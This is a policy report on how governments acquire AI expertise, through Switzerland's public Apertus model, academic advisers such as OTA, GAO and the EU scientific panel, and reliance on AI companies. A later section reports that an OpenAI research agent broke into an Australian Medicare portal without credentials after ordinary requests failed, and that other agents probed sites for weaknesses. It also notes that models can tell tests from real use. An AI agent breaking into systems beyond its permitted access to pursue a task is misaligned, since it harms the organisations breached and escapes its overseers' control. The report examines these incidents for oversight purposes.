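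Britain set up a central team of engineers, the Incubator for AI, in 2023. One of its tools, Consult, sorts the public's replies to policy proposals into themes. In May 2025 the government announced that Consult had found nearly the same themes as officials in more than 2,000 replies to a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures. The government, which owns the tool, also predicted that wider use could save about £20 million a year, but the comparison with officials is better evidence. Because the team's tools rely on commercial language models, its engineers can learn how often a model puts a reply under the wrong theme but not how the developer trained it.

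### The argument for public AI

Some researchers want governments to build the underlying models as well. Vincent, Bau and colleagues (2023), in *An Alternative to Regulation*, argue for "public AI", meaning AI models that public bodies fund, provide and govern, and that anyone can use. It might take the form of a national agency, like a health service, or a public alternative to commercial chatbots. One of their main reasons is that building AI makes public institutions better regulators, because it gives them practical experience they cannot get from regulating at a distance.

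For governments to learn how to regulate AI by building it, the work has to teach officials things they could not learn by reading about AI or buying it. That knowledge has to be useful for regulation, and governments have to build well enough that it applies to the systems companies make. Vincent and colleagues write that "there is no replacement for actually building AI", but they offer little evidence for this and were describing a movement they wanted to advance. Switzerland has since built a large language model with public money, so their argument can now be tested.

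### What the builders of Apertus learned

Two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released the language model Apertus in September 2025. They published its weights, its training code and the scripts for reproducing its training data, so that anyone can inspect or rebuild the model. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues describe how they made it in *Apertus* (2025). They trained the larger of the two original versions, which has 70 billion weights, on 15 trillion tokens, or pieces of words, in 1,811 languages.

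An outsider can estimate the computing this took with a common rule of thumb, six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. For 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, that gives 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The team's more careful estimate is 6.74 × 10²⁴. The team used up to 4,096 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of the computing in training. At that scale each chip handled 723 tokens a second, so the whole run should have taken about 59 days. But the team estimates a realistic run would take about 90 days, even with everything already set up.

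Much of the engineering aimed to reduce such delays. Slow file storage made training speed erratic until the engineers moved the data to faster drives. A fault in the chipmaker's software interrupted some processors at unpredictable times, and another in the operating system crashed whole machines. At full scale the team expected a failure every few hours, so it saved the model's state every 250 steps and restarted from the last copy.

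These details support the first premise up to a point. The rule of thumb leaves out the extra month, and a customer who rents the finished model never sees it. But Hernández-Cano and colleagues wrote it all down, so an official can now read about it. Reading would not give her the engineers' sense of which fault to suspect next time, but she could acquire some of it by talking to them regularly, as Collins did with his physicists. Reading and regular conversation can therefore partly replace building AI, as long as somebody who has built it is free to talk. Engineers at private companies usually have secrets to keep, but the Apertus team set out to publish everything.

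### From building to regulating

Some of what the team learned bears directly on regulation. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and Apertus is about a third below that threshold. A regulator might try to check a company's figure using the hours its chips ran. Apertus's main run took about 6 million GPU hours, excluding failures and downtime, while 90 days on 4,096 chips comes to 8.8 million. A regulator who mistook one kind of figure for the other could be wrong by almost half, which might put a model on the wrong side of the threshold.

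The project also tested whether developers could train a large model while respecting website owners' objections to copying. Owners can use a file called robots.txt to tell automated programs which pages not to collect. The team left out the pages of owners who had opted out by January 2025, even where someone had collected those pages years earlier. Companies can therefore no longer claim that training a large model this way is impossible, but they can still object that the rule limits what a model can learn from. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, a programme that has adapted Apertus for Southeast Asian languages, told Swissinfo in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* that developers of fully open models have to do without some data, which affects their models' performance.

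Training Apertus could not give its builders the answers to other regulatory questions, such as whether a particular company had withheld a bad test result or what a court would count as negligence.

The knowledge also has to reach the regulator. The Apertus technical report credits about 100 people from universities, research institutes, the supercomputing centre and a law firm, and none lists a ministry or regulator as an employer. So "government" learned from Apertus in much the same sense as it knew about software during the Toyota investigation, when the road-safety agency had to borrow experts from NASA. Vincent and colleagues' second premise therefore depends on an arrangement they do not describe, such as lending engineers to the regulator for a year or placing some of its officials in the project.

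### Is it good enough?

Apertus had more than four million downloads in its first year, according to Swissinfo. Downloads are a poor measure of use, because one person can download a model many times or never run it. Oleg Lavrovsky, who leads the project's user community, knew of at least 70 deployments outside the project and more than 100 adapted versions.

The canton of Ticino runs its own translation service on Apertus so that it can translate sensitive documents without sending them to a commercial provider, according to EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026). Its migration office benefits most because it handles personal papers in many languages. A newsroom in Basel also uses the model, to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts for politicians who have changed their positions.

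Other results are less encouraging. In the project's own tests, the original 70-billion-parameter Apertus model scored well below other freely downloadable models of similar size in programming, mathematics and reasoning. Liip, a Zurich digital agency, tried Apertus in a tool that answers residents' questions about the city. It found that version 1.5, released in July 2026, followed instructions better and more often declined to answer when it lacked information. But it was still worse than commercial models at keeping every part of an answer faithful to its sources, and Liip has not used Apertus for clients.

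Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy, a Ticino firm that works extensively with Apertus, estimated that the first version of Apertus was about two years behind the best American models when it came out. This is one person's estimate, but his firm has no obvious reason to understate the model's quality.

Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, says that Apertus is not meant to compete with private companies' frontier models. Vincent and colleagues had warned that public AI must be at least competitive or risk irrelevance, though they added that governments might still gain expertise from an uncompetitive model. Apertus can be useful to Ticino's translators while being two years behind the frontier, because they do not need the best model. Regulators of frontier models, however, have to understand systems that can do things Apertus cannot.

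Some of the experience of building Apertus probably carries over, because a company that trains a larger model also has to cope with failing chips and decide which data to leave out. But Artificialy found Apertus weaker than other open models at agentic tasks, in which a model carries out several steps by itself, such as comparing flights and booking one. Apertus's builders therefore have less chance to study what a highly capable agent does when it meets an obstacle. A government that wants to know this has to test commercial models, because studying Apertus more carefully would not reveal it.

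Public builders also have fewer users to learn from than companies, which see every day how huge numbers of people use their models and where the answers disappoint them. Blick's *Apertus 2.0* reports that since September 2026, people who use Apertus through Lumo, an assistant from the Swiss company Proton, have been able to opt in to sharing their chats anonymously with the researchers. These chats will help, but the people who share them may not be typical users.

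Apertus 2.0, which the team is already training, may narrow the gap. It is due in 2027 and will focus on programming, mathematics and agents. Schlag says it will be the largest model the project can train on its own infrastructure. Switzerland would therefore need more chips to train a larger one.

### What it costs

Swiss spending on the wider programme is modest for a national project. The Swiss AI Initiative began in December 2023 with more than 10 million GPU hours on Alps, the national supercomputer, and 20 million Swiss francs. The money covers 2025 to 2028, according to the ETH Board's *ETH Zurich and EPFL enhance collaboration to boost AI in Switzerland*. The computing time also supports models for particular fields, according to EPFL's *Apertus*, so neither figure is the cost of Apertus itself. If a GPU hour cost two francs to rent, the main training run alone would have cost 12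 million francs, excluding salaries.

Running a model takes further resources. An organisation called Public AI offers Apertus to the public and has set aside more than 115,000 GPU hours in over five countries to do so, according to its announcement, *With love, from Switzerland* (2025).

The money may matter less than the research other scientists could have done on the machine. Alps has 10,752 GPUs, so a run on 4,096 of them occupies 38 per cent of the machine for months. Lavrovsky acknowledges debate about how Switzerland allocates its computing time. A climate scientist who waits longer for her results might reasonably ask why the country needs a language model that performs worse than free foreign ones.

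Schlag answers that access to foreign AI is not guaranteed. Blick gives the example of Anthropic blocking Claude in June 2026 because of US export controls. A country with its own model and engineers would have a fallback, even if a worse one. That is a good reason to keep the ability to build models, but it is separate from the need for better regulators. A government that only wanted expertise could get much of it for less money by having officials adapt and test an existing open model. They would learn how training data changes a model's answers, though not how to run 4,096 chips at once.

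The Swiss programme also lends computing time to other researchers. It gave out 8.5 million GPU hours in its third round for large projects, and applications for a fourth closed in September 2026, according to EPFL's *Swiss AI Initiative*. Applicants must describe a research agenda that needs a lot of computing, so reviewers learn what researchers plan to do and what they think it will take, much as DARPA's programme managers did in the 1960s. But companies with their own data centres don't need to apply, so reviewers will learn little about the work that governments find hardest to follow.

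### Judging one's own model

A government that builds AI may be too lenient with it. Ministers who have praised a national model will be reluctant to hear that it is unsafe, and any colleagues who check the model may miss the same flaws as the engineers who built it. A government could also write rules that its own model already meets, which would burden private competitors.

Before releasing Apertus, the team that built it tried to get the model to give dangerous answers about matters such as weapons and medical disinformation, and found nothing they thought justified a delay. They may well have been right, since the model was less capable than others already available. But they had spent months building it, which could have biased their judgment.

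Governments can have this conflict of interest even when they don't build language models. Australian officials misled the Ombudsman to protect Robodebt, and an agency that has spent millions on a vendor's product may be just as reluctant to admit a mistake. The usual remedy is to give the builder and the overseer separate budgets and superiors. Openness also helps, because outsiders can download Apertus and repeat its safety tests without permission, which they cannot do with most commercial models.

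However, if the regulator is kept separate from the builders, its staff lose regular contact with people they could learn from. Lending engineers to the regulator would restore some of that contact, provided that nobody has to judge a model they helped to build. In a small country, many of the experts may have worked on the same model, so the regulator might have to look abroad for someone to examine it.

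## Knowledge from universities and independent researchers

Governments can also learn about AI from researchers at universities and independent institutes, who neither sell it nor work for the state. These researchers have technical expertise and, unlike company engineers, usually want to publish what they find. But they seldom work in government for long, and many depend on AI companies for funding, computing power or their next job.

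### How academics reach government

Academic knowledge reaches government through five main channels, whose usual terms are as follows:

| Channel | Who pays | How long the knowledge stays | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing advisory body | The government, often only fees and expenses | For the members' terms, usually a few years | The body, apart from confidential material |
| Commissioned study | The agency or legislature that asked for it | The report lasts, but its committee disbands | The institution that did the study |
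| Joint project | The agency and the university share the cost | As long as the agency's own participants stay | Both, if the agency agrees to release results from its data |
| Temporary posting | The agency and the university, by negotiation | Usually two years, at most four | The agency decides about official work |
| Fellowship in a legislature | Usually a charity or scientific society, sometimes with company money | About a year | Usually nobody, since the advice is private |

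Advisory bodies are cheap and quick to set up, as von Knebel notes, but a government can ignore them or appoint too many members from one background. The European Union's High-Level Expert Group on AI had 52 members, only four of them ethicists. Its guidelines won praise abroad, but the group dropped proposed red lines on autonomous weapons and the surveillance of citizens. An advisory body is also more useful if it can choose its own subjects, because officials may not ask about a problem they would rather avoid. According to the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, the EU's standing ethics group, which published an opinion on AI in November 2026, can choose its own.

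The US National Academies carry out many commissioned studies, including the review of the Toyota investigation. Under an 1863 law, the government pays the cost of a study but no additional fee.

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets a US federal agency borrow a professor for up to two years and extend the loan by two more. Suppose a statistician on such a loan sets up the random rechecks that a benefits agency uses to measure its error rate. If nobody else can draw the sample when she returns to her university, the agency can no longer measure that rate. She should therefore spend part of her posting training a successor. Von Knebel warns that borrowed expertise can make an agency more dependent if it doesn't build its own.

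### The Office of Technology Assessment

The US Congress once had its own office for bringing academic knowledge into lawmaking, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Congress created it in 1972, partly because legislators were tired of relying on the executive branch's experts to judge its proposals. This history comes mainly from the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*.

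A board of six senators and six representatives, with equal numbers from each party, oversaw the Office of Technology Assessment. A study usually began with a request from the chair of a congressional committee. The office's staff then formed a team from several disciplines, hired contractors and consulted a panel of outside experts and interested groups. In some years as many as 1,500 outsiders took part, according to the office's *Annual Report to the Congress* (1996). The report set out several options without recommending one and went to Congress and the public at the same time, according to The Scientist's *Can the Office of Technology Assessment Be Privatized*.

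Over two decades the office produced about 750 publications, from full assessments to workshop proceedings. It was small for this amount of work. Congress capped its permanent staff at 143 for its last decade, and its budget peaked at $21.3 million in 1995.

Executive agencies had to give the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) information on request, and its board could subpoena witnesses and documents by majority vote, but the law did not let it run laboratories or test facilities. An OTA for AI with the same powers could perhaps demand a company's test results, but it would have to ask someone else to repeat the tests.

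In 1995 a new Republican majority that wanted smaller government stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Its main argument was that OTA duplicated the work of other agencies. Ron Packard, who chaired the House subcommittee responsible, admitted that OTA had done a good job but said that GAO and the Congressional Research Service could do the same work. Critics also complained that OTA's studies took too long, as a full report could take 18 months or more. Some Republicans thought the office was biased, mainly because it had doubted that President Reagan's missile shield would work.

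The complaint about speed was partly fair, though the office also gave briefings and testified to committees while its studies were under way. Such an office can work quickly. Germany's parliament kept its equivalent, which published a study of generative AI within six months of ChatGPT's launch, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*.

The charge of bias is harder to judge. A finding that a weapon will not work as promised is technical, but it helps one side of a political argument. A report for the Wilson Center pointed out that choosing what to study also involves value judgements. The board was split equally between the parties to guard against partisanship. In 1995 its Republican chairman, Amo Houghton, fought to save the office by proposing to move it into the Congressional Research Service and cut its budget by about a third, but Congress closed it.

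### GAO's technology staff

Events after 1995 count against the duplication argument. Congress briefly asked the National Academies for more studies but soon went back to its old level. In 2001 it gave GAO up to $500,000 for a trial technology assessment, on biometrics at the border. GAO completed 16 assessments between 2002 and 2019, so for years no other body in Congress did this work on anything like OTA's scale. (OTA's 750 publications included many short ones, so the two totals are not directly comparable.)

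In 2019 GAO set up a Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team with 49 staff, and Transformer reports that the team now has more than 100. Its work includes scanning for new technologies, assessing them, supplying data analysis and connecting Congress with outside experts (GAO, 2025).

The team is approaching OTA's size, but it has no board of legislators to choose its subjects and defend its budget. As of 2020, no law specifically authorised it to carry out technology assessments, and it relied on instructions in the reports that accompany spending bills. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told Transformer that the team was "better than nothing" but not a full replacement for OTA.

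GAO as a whole is shrinking. Its 2027 budget request would fund the equivalent of 3,210 full-time staff, 10.2 per cent fewer than at the end of 2024. The request lists emerging technology as a priority, so the technology team may avoid the cuts.

Congress never repealed the law that created OTA, so it could revive the office by funding it. In 2019 the House voted $6 million for this, but the final budget left it out. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation, another think tank, estimates that an equivalent would now cost close to $100 million a year.

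### Borrowed staff in Congress

Samuel Hammond, also of the Foundation for American Innovation, told Transformer in 2026 that Congress has "a dearth of technical talent overall, but especially on the right". Congressional staff often come to him knowing only that their boss wants to do something about AI. He sees the problem up close, but his organisation runs a fellowship that trains such staff, which gives him a reason to stress it.

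The evidence from 2026 is mostly interviews like his. Older studies reached similar conclusions. In a 2016 survey cited by the Brennan Center, 81 per cent of senior congressional staff called access to non-partisan expertise very important, while 24 per cent were very satisfied with their access. The Harvard Gazette (2019) reported that Harvard researchers who interviewed more than 140 people in and around Congress also found a shortage. Neither study measured knowledge of AI, and both came before ChatGPT.

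Several fellowships try to fill the gap. TechCongress places equal numbers of technologists with Democrats and Republicans to write memos, do research and prepare hearings. One of its 2026 fellows, a software developer, joined Representative Lori Trahan's office, according to TechCongress' *January 2026 Congressional Innovation Fellows*. That June, Trahan and a Republican colleague, Jay Obernolte, released a nearly 270-page draft law on frontier models. A legislator with a draft that long needs someone in the office who can tell which clauses an engineer could not follow.

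In 2023 an earlier scheme, run by the American Association for the Advancement of Science, placed six AI specialists with five senators and one Senate committee for a year, according to Akin's *Senator Offices Appoint Technical AI Advisors* (2023). Some had worked at Microsoft, Meta or Google. Politico reported that December that AI companies, including Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, had helped to pay for the scheme.

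That does not show that any fellow favoured a sponsor, and an office without fellows may rely even more on company briefings. But a senator cannot easily tell whether the author of a private memo left something out, whereas other experts could check a published OTA report. Kosar broadly approves of the fellowships but asks why Congress doesn't hire such people itself.

Most fellows leave after a year or so and take their knowledge with them. The Fulcrum reported that some TechCongress fellows got permanent jobs in Congress, which is probably the most useful thing a fellowship can achieve.

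### The EU's scientific panel

The European Union's main law on AI, the AI Act, provides for one scientific panel of outside experts to advise both national authorities and the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models. The Commission appointed 60 experts to the panel on 1 June 2026 for renewable two-year terms.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) bars panel members, during their term, from working for an AI provider or having a contract with one that could affect their independence. It does not exclude former employees such as Miles Brundage, who left OpenAI in 2024 and now sits on the panel. This is a sensible compromise, since a ban on everyone who had worked at a leading company would exclude much of the relevant experience.

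The panel's main power is the qualified alert, a formal warning that a model may pose a concrete risk across the EU or may belong in the AI Act's class of models with systemic risk. Issuing an alert requires a simple majority (31 of the 60 members). An alert lets the Commission demand documents from the company, test the model and require changes, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026).

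The panel's members have expertise but limited access to information from companies. At least 20 members must support a request for such information before it goes to the AI Office, which may refuse it. If the office agrees, the Commission sends the request to the company, and only the few members working on that task see the reply. The panel may prepare an alert without being asked, but the rules provide fees only for tasks that the AI Office has requested. Members who suspect that the office has missed something may therefore have to investigate unpaid, alongside their regular jobs.

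Member states also insisted on national quotas for the panel. Before the appointments, Zenner (2025), an adviser in the European Parliament, objected in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* that the smallest states might not have a suitable expert. Zenner wanted specialists who had tested frontier models themselves. At least 48 of the 60 members had to come from the EU, Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein, and 49 do. The Commission filled 11 of the 12 places open to other nationals, which suggests it wanted more of them. It appointed some specialists of the kind Zenner wanted, such as Hjalmar Wijk of METR, an American non-profit that tests frontier models.

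It is too early to judge the panel's work. On 9 October it held a special meeting on incidents in which developers had lost control of models, and on AI that improves itself. The European Commission's page about the panel, last updated on 5 November, lists no alerts. The members first met in person on 23 November, according to the Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

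### The International AI Safety Report

Governments that met at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 commissioned the International AI Safety Report, a shared review of the evidence on advanced AI. Its chair is the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who also sits on the EU panel. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, with contributions from more than 100 experts. Advisers nominated by about 30 countries and several international organisations commented on the drafts, but the writers decided what went in. The UK government provides the secretariat. Like OTA's studies, the report makes no policy recommendations.

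The report is most useful to a state that has no institute to test models. Suppose the health ministry of a small country is considering a chatbot for patients. The report warns that good results in tests before release do not reliably predict how a model will behave in use, and that some models can distinguish tests from real use. Without paying for any research, an official who has read this can ask the vendor for a trial with local patients' questions, in the local language.

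The report does not give her the chatbot's error rate, because it reviews published research and does not test particular products. It also appears only about once a year, although shorter updates came out between the first two editions. Nor does it include results that companies have kept private, which the ministry cannot see either.

### How independent are universities?

Many AI researchers now leave universities as soon as they finish their doctorates. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson (*Science*, 2023) found that the share of new AI PhD graduates in North America going into industry rose from 21 per cent in 2004 to about 70 per cent in 2020. Stanford University's *AI Index* puts the share at about 71 per cent in 2022, with 20 per cent staying in academia. Only 0.7 per cent went into government in 2021.

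Universities have largely stopped training the biggest models. Industry built 11 per cent of the largest models in 2010 and 96 per cent in 2021, according to Ahmed and colleagues. In the *AI Index*'s broader class of "notable" models, industry's share rose from about 60 per cent in 2023 to nearly 90 per cent in 2024. Switzerland's Apertus is an exception, but academics who want to study a frontier model have to use a company's.

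Researchers' dependence on AI companies limits their access more than their expertise. A researcher can prompt a commercial model, but she usually cannot examine versions the company hasn't released. The company may also close her account if her tests break its terms of use. In 2024, hundreds of researchers signed an open letter asking AI companies to promise not to suspend or sue people who test their models in good faith.

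It is harder to find out who pays for university AI research. Across all subjects, business funded only about 6 per cent of research and development at American universities in 2023, while the federal government funded more than half. AI probably relies more on companies than most subjects do. In a 2021 paper on four leading North American universities, Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla found that more than half of the AI academics whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology companies. That figure is old, covers only elite universities and counts small and large grants alike. It also does not show that the money changed anyone's results.

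Academics therefore differ in how independent they are. A researcher with a permanent post and public funding who studies a system used in her own hospital has little to fear from its vendor. A doctoral student who needs a company's computing power to finish her thesis, and hopes to work there afterwards, may avoid a question that would embarrass the company. An agency choosing an adviser can ask about current grants, free computing and job offers, which the EU panel's declarations of interest partly cover.

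### What outsiders have found

Some outside researchers have found serious problems that neither the vendor nor the agency had reported. Hundreds of American hospitals used a system from the software company Epic to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2021 Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan checked its warnings against the records of about 27,700 patients at the university's hospital. The system performed much worse than Epic had reported, missing two-thirds of the sepsis cases while raising alerts on 18 per cent of all hospital stays.

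Elzayn and colleagues, a team that included Daniel Ho and Treasury economists, reported in 2023 that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. The IRS could not easily see whether its audits fell more heavily on one group because it does not record taxpayers' race. The team estimated race from people's names and where they lived. The range is wide because this method gives only a probability that any one person is Black.

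The researchers then simulated different ways of choosing whom to audit. Suppose an auditor has time for one of two tax returns. The first has a 90 per cent chance of containing a $1,000 error, so auditing it recovers $900 on average. The second has a 30 per cent chance of containing a $20,000 error, so auditing it recovers $6,000 on average. An agency that wants to avoid fruitless audits will choose the first return, while one that wants to recover the most unpaid tax will choose the second.

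In the simulations, choosing returns to find the most unpaid tax did not lead to higher audit rates for Black taxpayers. Trying to avoid fruitless audits tended to raise those rates, as did focusing on wrongly claimed tax credits instead of all unpaid tax. The agency's choice of goal could produce the disparity by itself, even if the model did not know anyone's race. In May 2023 the IRS commissioner told Congress that the agency's own early research supported the finding.

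The team needed statistical skill and millions of confidential tax records, which it could use because the Treasury took part. Researchers who study a company's language model seldom have a partner with that kind of access, and when they do, it is usually the company itself.

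## Knowledge from AI companies and the risk of dependence

The company that makes a frontier model holds nearly all the useful records about it. It knows what data went into training, which tests gave bad results, what users ask for and when the model did something nobody intended. Its staff have spent months with models that no outsider has seen. Officials who refused to talk to AI companies would keep their independence, but they would be badly informed.

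Few regulators could search an AI company's records on the scale that OpenAI has, even if they had the data. In July 2026 some of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company then looked for other cases in which its models had misbehaved. By October it was spending more than $500,000 a day and using about 7,000 processors to examine 50 petabytes of data, and it had warned more than 100 organisations, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. For comparison, Switzerland's national supercomputer has only about one and a half times as many processors.

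Officials often have to trust what AI companies report about their own systems. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026) reports that Anthropic told an Australian parliamentary hearing it had reviewed hundreds of millions of conversation records and found no similar intrusions into Australian sites. Nobody outside the company could easily check that finding.

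### How company knowledge reaches officials

Company knowledge is easiest to get from system cards, which developers publish with a new model to describe its abilities, its risks and the tests they ran. Anyone can read and criticise a system card, but the company chooses the tests and decides how much detail to give. Developers averaged 58 out of 100 in 2024 and about 40 in 2025 on Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores how much they disclose. Changes to the index's questions may explain part of the fall. Developers also usually publish a system card when they release a model, which is too late for models still used only inside the company.

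In a private briefing, officials can ask about things the company would not publish, such as a model due in three months. They need interactional expertise to notice an evasive answer. No rival or academic is present to point out what the company left out.

Mandatory reporting laws specify what a company must disclose, to whom and how fast. Since January 2026, California has given frontier developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Such a law helps only with incidents that it defines and that the company has noticed.

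People who move from companies into government bring knowledge that nobody has written down. A former employee knows which records the company keeps and can request them, while a colleague who has always worked in government may not realise that logs of training runs exist. But her knowledge goes out of date, perhaps within a year or two.

### The Medicare breach

On 18 June 2026 (early on the 19th in Australia), an internal OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines. It failed to get non-public data from one Australian health institute and turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Services Australia, the agency that replaced the department behind Robodebt, runs the portal. The agent got the server to carry out instructions without an account or password. It then read internal program files and settings and created a small test file, according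 to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages tabled in parliament.

The direct harm was small. OpenAI said the agent had reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names, but OpenAI had found no evidence that it accessed patients' records. Diario TI's *Un agente de OpenAI accedió sin autorización a un portal de Medicare* explains that the portal was also separate from the systems that handle claims and payments. But the government was alarmed by how long it took to find out.

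OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August, 54 days after it happened, while reviewing its models' activity in training. It emailed Services Australia 30 days later, on 10 September. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He conceded that it should have told those affected much sooner, even with partial information.

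The government then caused further delay. OpenAI had emailed an inbox for public tips about security flaws. Staff checked it once a day and did not see the email for almost 36 hours. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear about it until nine days after the email. OpenAI had offered a briefing in its email, but the company and the agency first held a technical conversation on 22 September, according to Diario TI. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the breach two days later.

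A law requiring companies to report within 48 hours of discovery would have brought the news forward by about four weeks, to mid-August. It would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI noticed or the nine-day delay inside the government. Shortening the first would have required better monitoring, and shortening the second would have required a contact point that somebody checked.

### What Australia could have found by itself

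The agent broke into a government server, so the government may have had evidence of its own. An alert for a visitor who is repeatedly denied access and then gets in, or for an unexpected new file, could have revealed the breach in June. Setting up such an alert takes ordinary cybersecurity skills and no knowledge of AI. Yet Kwon agreed at the hearing that the breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not emailed the agency.

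Albanese said investigators would examine why government systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The government has not released the full review, apparently for national security reasons, so the public cannot tell whether the portal kept useful logs or whether anyone read them. The defence minister, Richard Marles, said the review showed "really good cybersecurity protections", as reported in Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. That may be true of the government's main systems, since the portal was an old one. But Services Australia already knew it had work to do, because it had agreed to ten recommendations from an earlier Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) audit of how it manages cyber incidents.

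With good logs, Services Australia would have known that an intruder had got in. But the government would probably still have needed OpenAI's records to learn what task the agent had been given, whether anyone at the company intended the break-in, and which other sites the agent had tried.

Transluce, an outside AI research organisation, identified three other episodes in May and June in which agents probed websites for weaknesses after ordinary requests had failed. In one episode, an agent probing the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare's site retrieved a public file from a test server. Transluce saw no evidence of a successful break-in and could link only two of the three episodes to agents attributed to OpenAI.

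The government's account changed as more information came in. In September Marles said that contacts with three other Australian sites appeared "entirely normal", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. One was the New South Wales crime statistics bureau. The state's premier later said that an agent had accessed a research database there. Kwon said OpenAI had told the state within 48 hours because it now monitored its models in real time. The company can evidently report quickly, though by then it was under heavy public pressure to do so.

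### What the inquiry recommended

The parliamentary committee had been studying AI since August, before the breach became public. On 12 October it advised Albanese to place independent experts inside the leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). On 10 November the government announced plans for an AI safety regulator that could penalise companies for failing to report incidents rapidly. It also accepted 18 recommendations from a separate review by its own agencies. The announced plan goes further than one of these recommendations, which was only to "consider" mandatory reporting with deadlines, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026).

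According to a summary by the law firm Piper Alderman, *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026), the committee's final report makes 46 recommendations, including clear deadlines for reporting incidents. The report also recommends that regulators be barred from penalising a company based on what it was required to tell certain authorities about possible unauthorised activity, though they could still investigate independently and penalise it on other evidence. Companies would then have less to fear from reporting early, but a regulator without its own investigators might never gather that other evidence. None of this is law yet, and the government plans to introduce its bill in 2027.

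Much will depend on which incidents count. Under California's law, a loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. The Medicare breach caused neither, so OpenAI would probably not have had to report it under that law. Even under a broad law, governments would need people who can follow up the reports. The head of the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked about the government's announcement, "Where are those people in the plan?"

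Britain has similar gaps. In November, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed mandatory incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers among the missing measures. A protected whistleblower could tell a regulator about a breach that her employer had chosen not to report.

### What regulatory capture means

Officials who depend on companies for facts may come to favour them. This danger is usually called regulatory capture, which scholars define in different ways. Here it means the shaping of public decisions to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. The economist Ernesto Dal Bó's broader definition, quoted in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), covers any process by which special interests affect what the state does. That definition is less useful here because OpenAI would count as having captured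 the Australian government if it had merely persuaded it to adopt the mandatory reporting that both say they want.

*Law Proofing the Future* argues that AI is especially prone to capture because the technology changes fast, companies know more than regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources. Policymakers who recognise their own ignorance turn to experts, who often work for the companies with the most to gain.

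Lobbying is the most visible form of capture, because the company asks openly for what it wants and many countries require it to register. Control of information is harder to see. A company can withhold a bad test result, or send so much material that nobody has time to find the result. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner described the second tactic in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010). An agency with two engineers could hardly check a 5,000-page filing in a month, even with access to every page.

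Officials can also come to share an industry's outlook without being pressured or bribed. Interactional expertise carries this risk because it comes from spending time with specialists. If the physicists Harry Collins studied had all shared a mistaken assumption, he might have picked it up along with their language. An official who talks only to AI companies may learn to treat a six-month delay as a disaster and an unexplained test result as routine.

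Hopes of future employment could make an official go easy on a company, or make her tougher if employers want people who know the rules well and have won hard cases. There is evidence for both. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (DeHaan and colleagues, 2015) found that lawyers who left the SEC, the financial regulator, for law firms that defend clients against it had generally been more aggressive in enforcement.

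Some people doubt that AI companies are the main threat. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that technology firms have seldom lobbied for rules to keep out competitors, and that many other groups would put pressure on a central AI regulator. Teachers, doctors and lawyers, for example, might want rules that protect their jobs from AI. This is a good reason not to watch only one industry. But the argument about lobbying does not address the fact that companies can also gain by preventing or weakening rules.

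### Evidence of influence

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 AI policy experts about regulatory capture in the United States. The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or rules that put too much weight on some goals. Fifteen of them named agenda-setting (influence over which problems policymakers discuss) as a way the industry gets what it wants. Thirteen named advocacy (including lobbying), ten named influence over academics, and nine named the management of information. Seven mentioned industry figures' status among officials, and seven mentioned influence over the media.

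These numbers reflect what experts believe and don't measure whether companies' influence changed any decision. If 15 people mention agenda-setting and seven mention status, agenda-setting may be more powerful or just easier to notice, since an official who has absorbed a company's outlook will not normally describe herself as captured.

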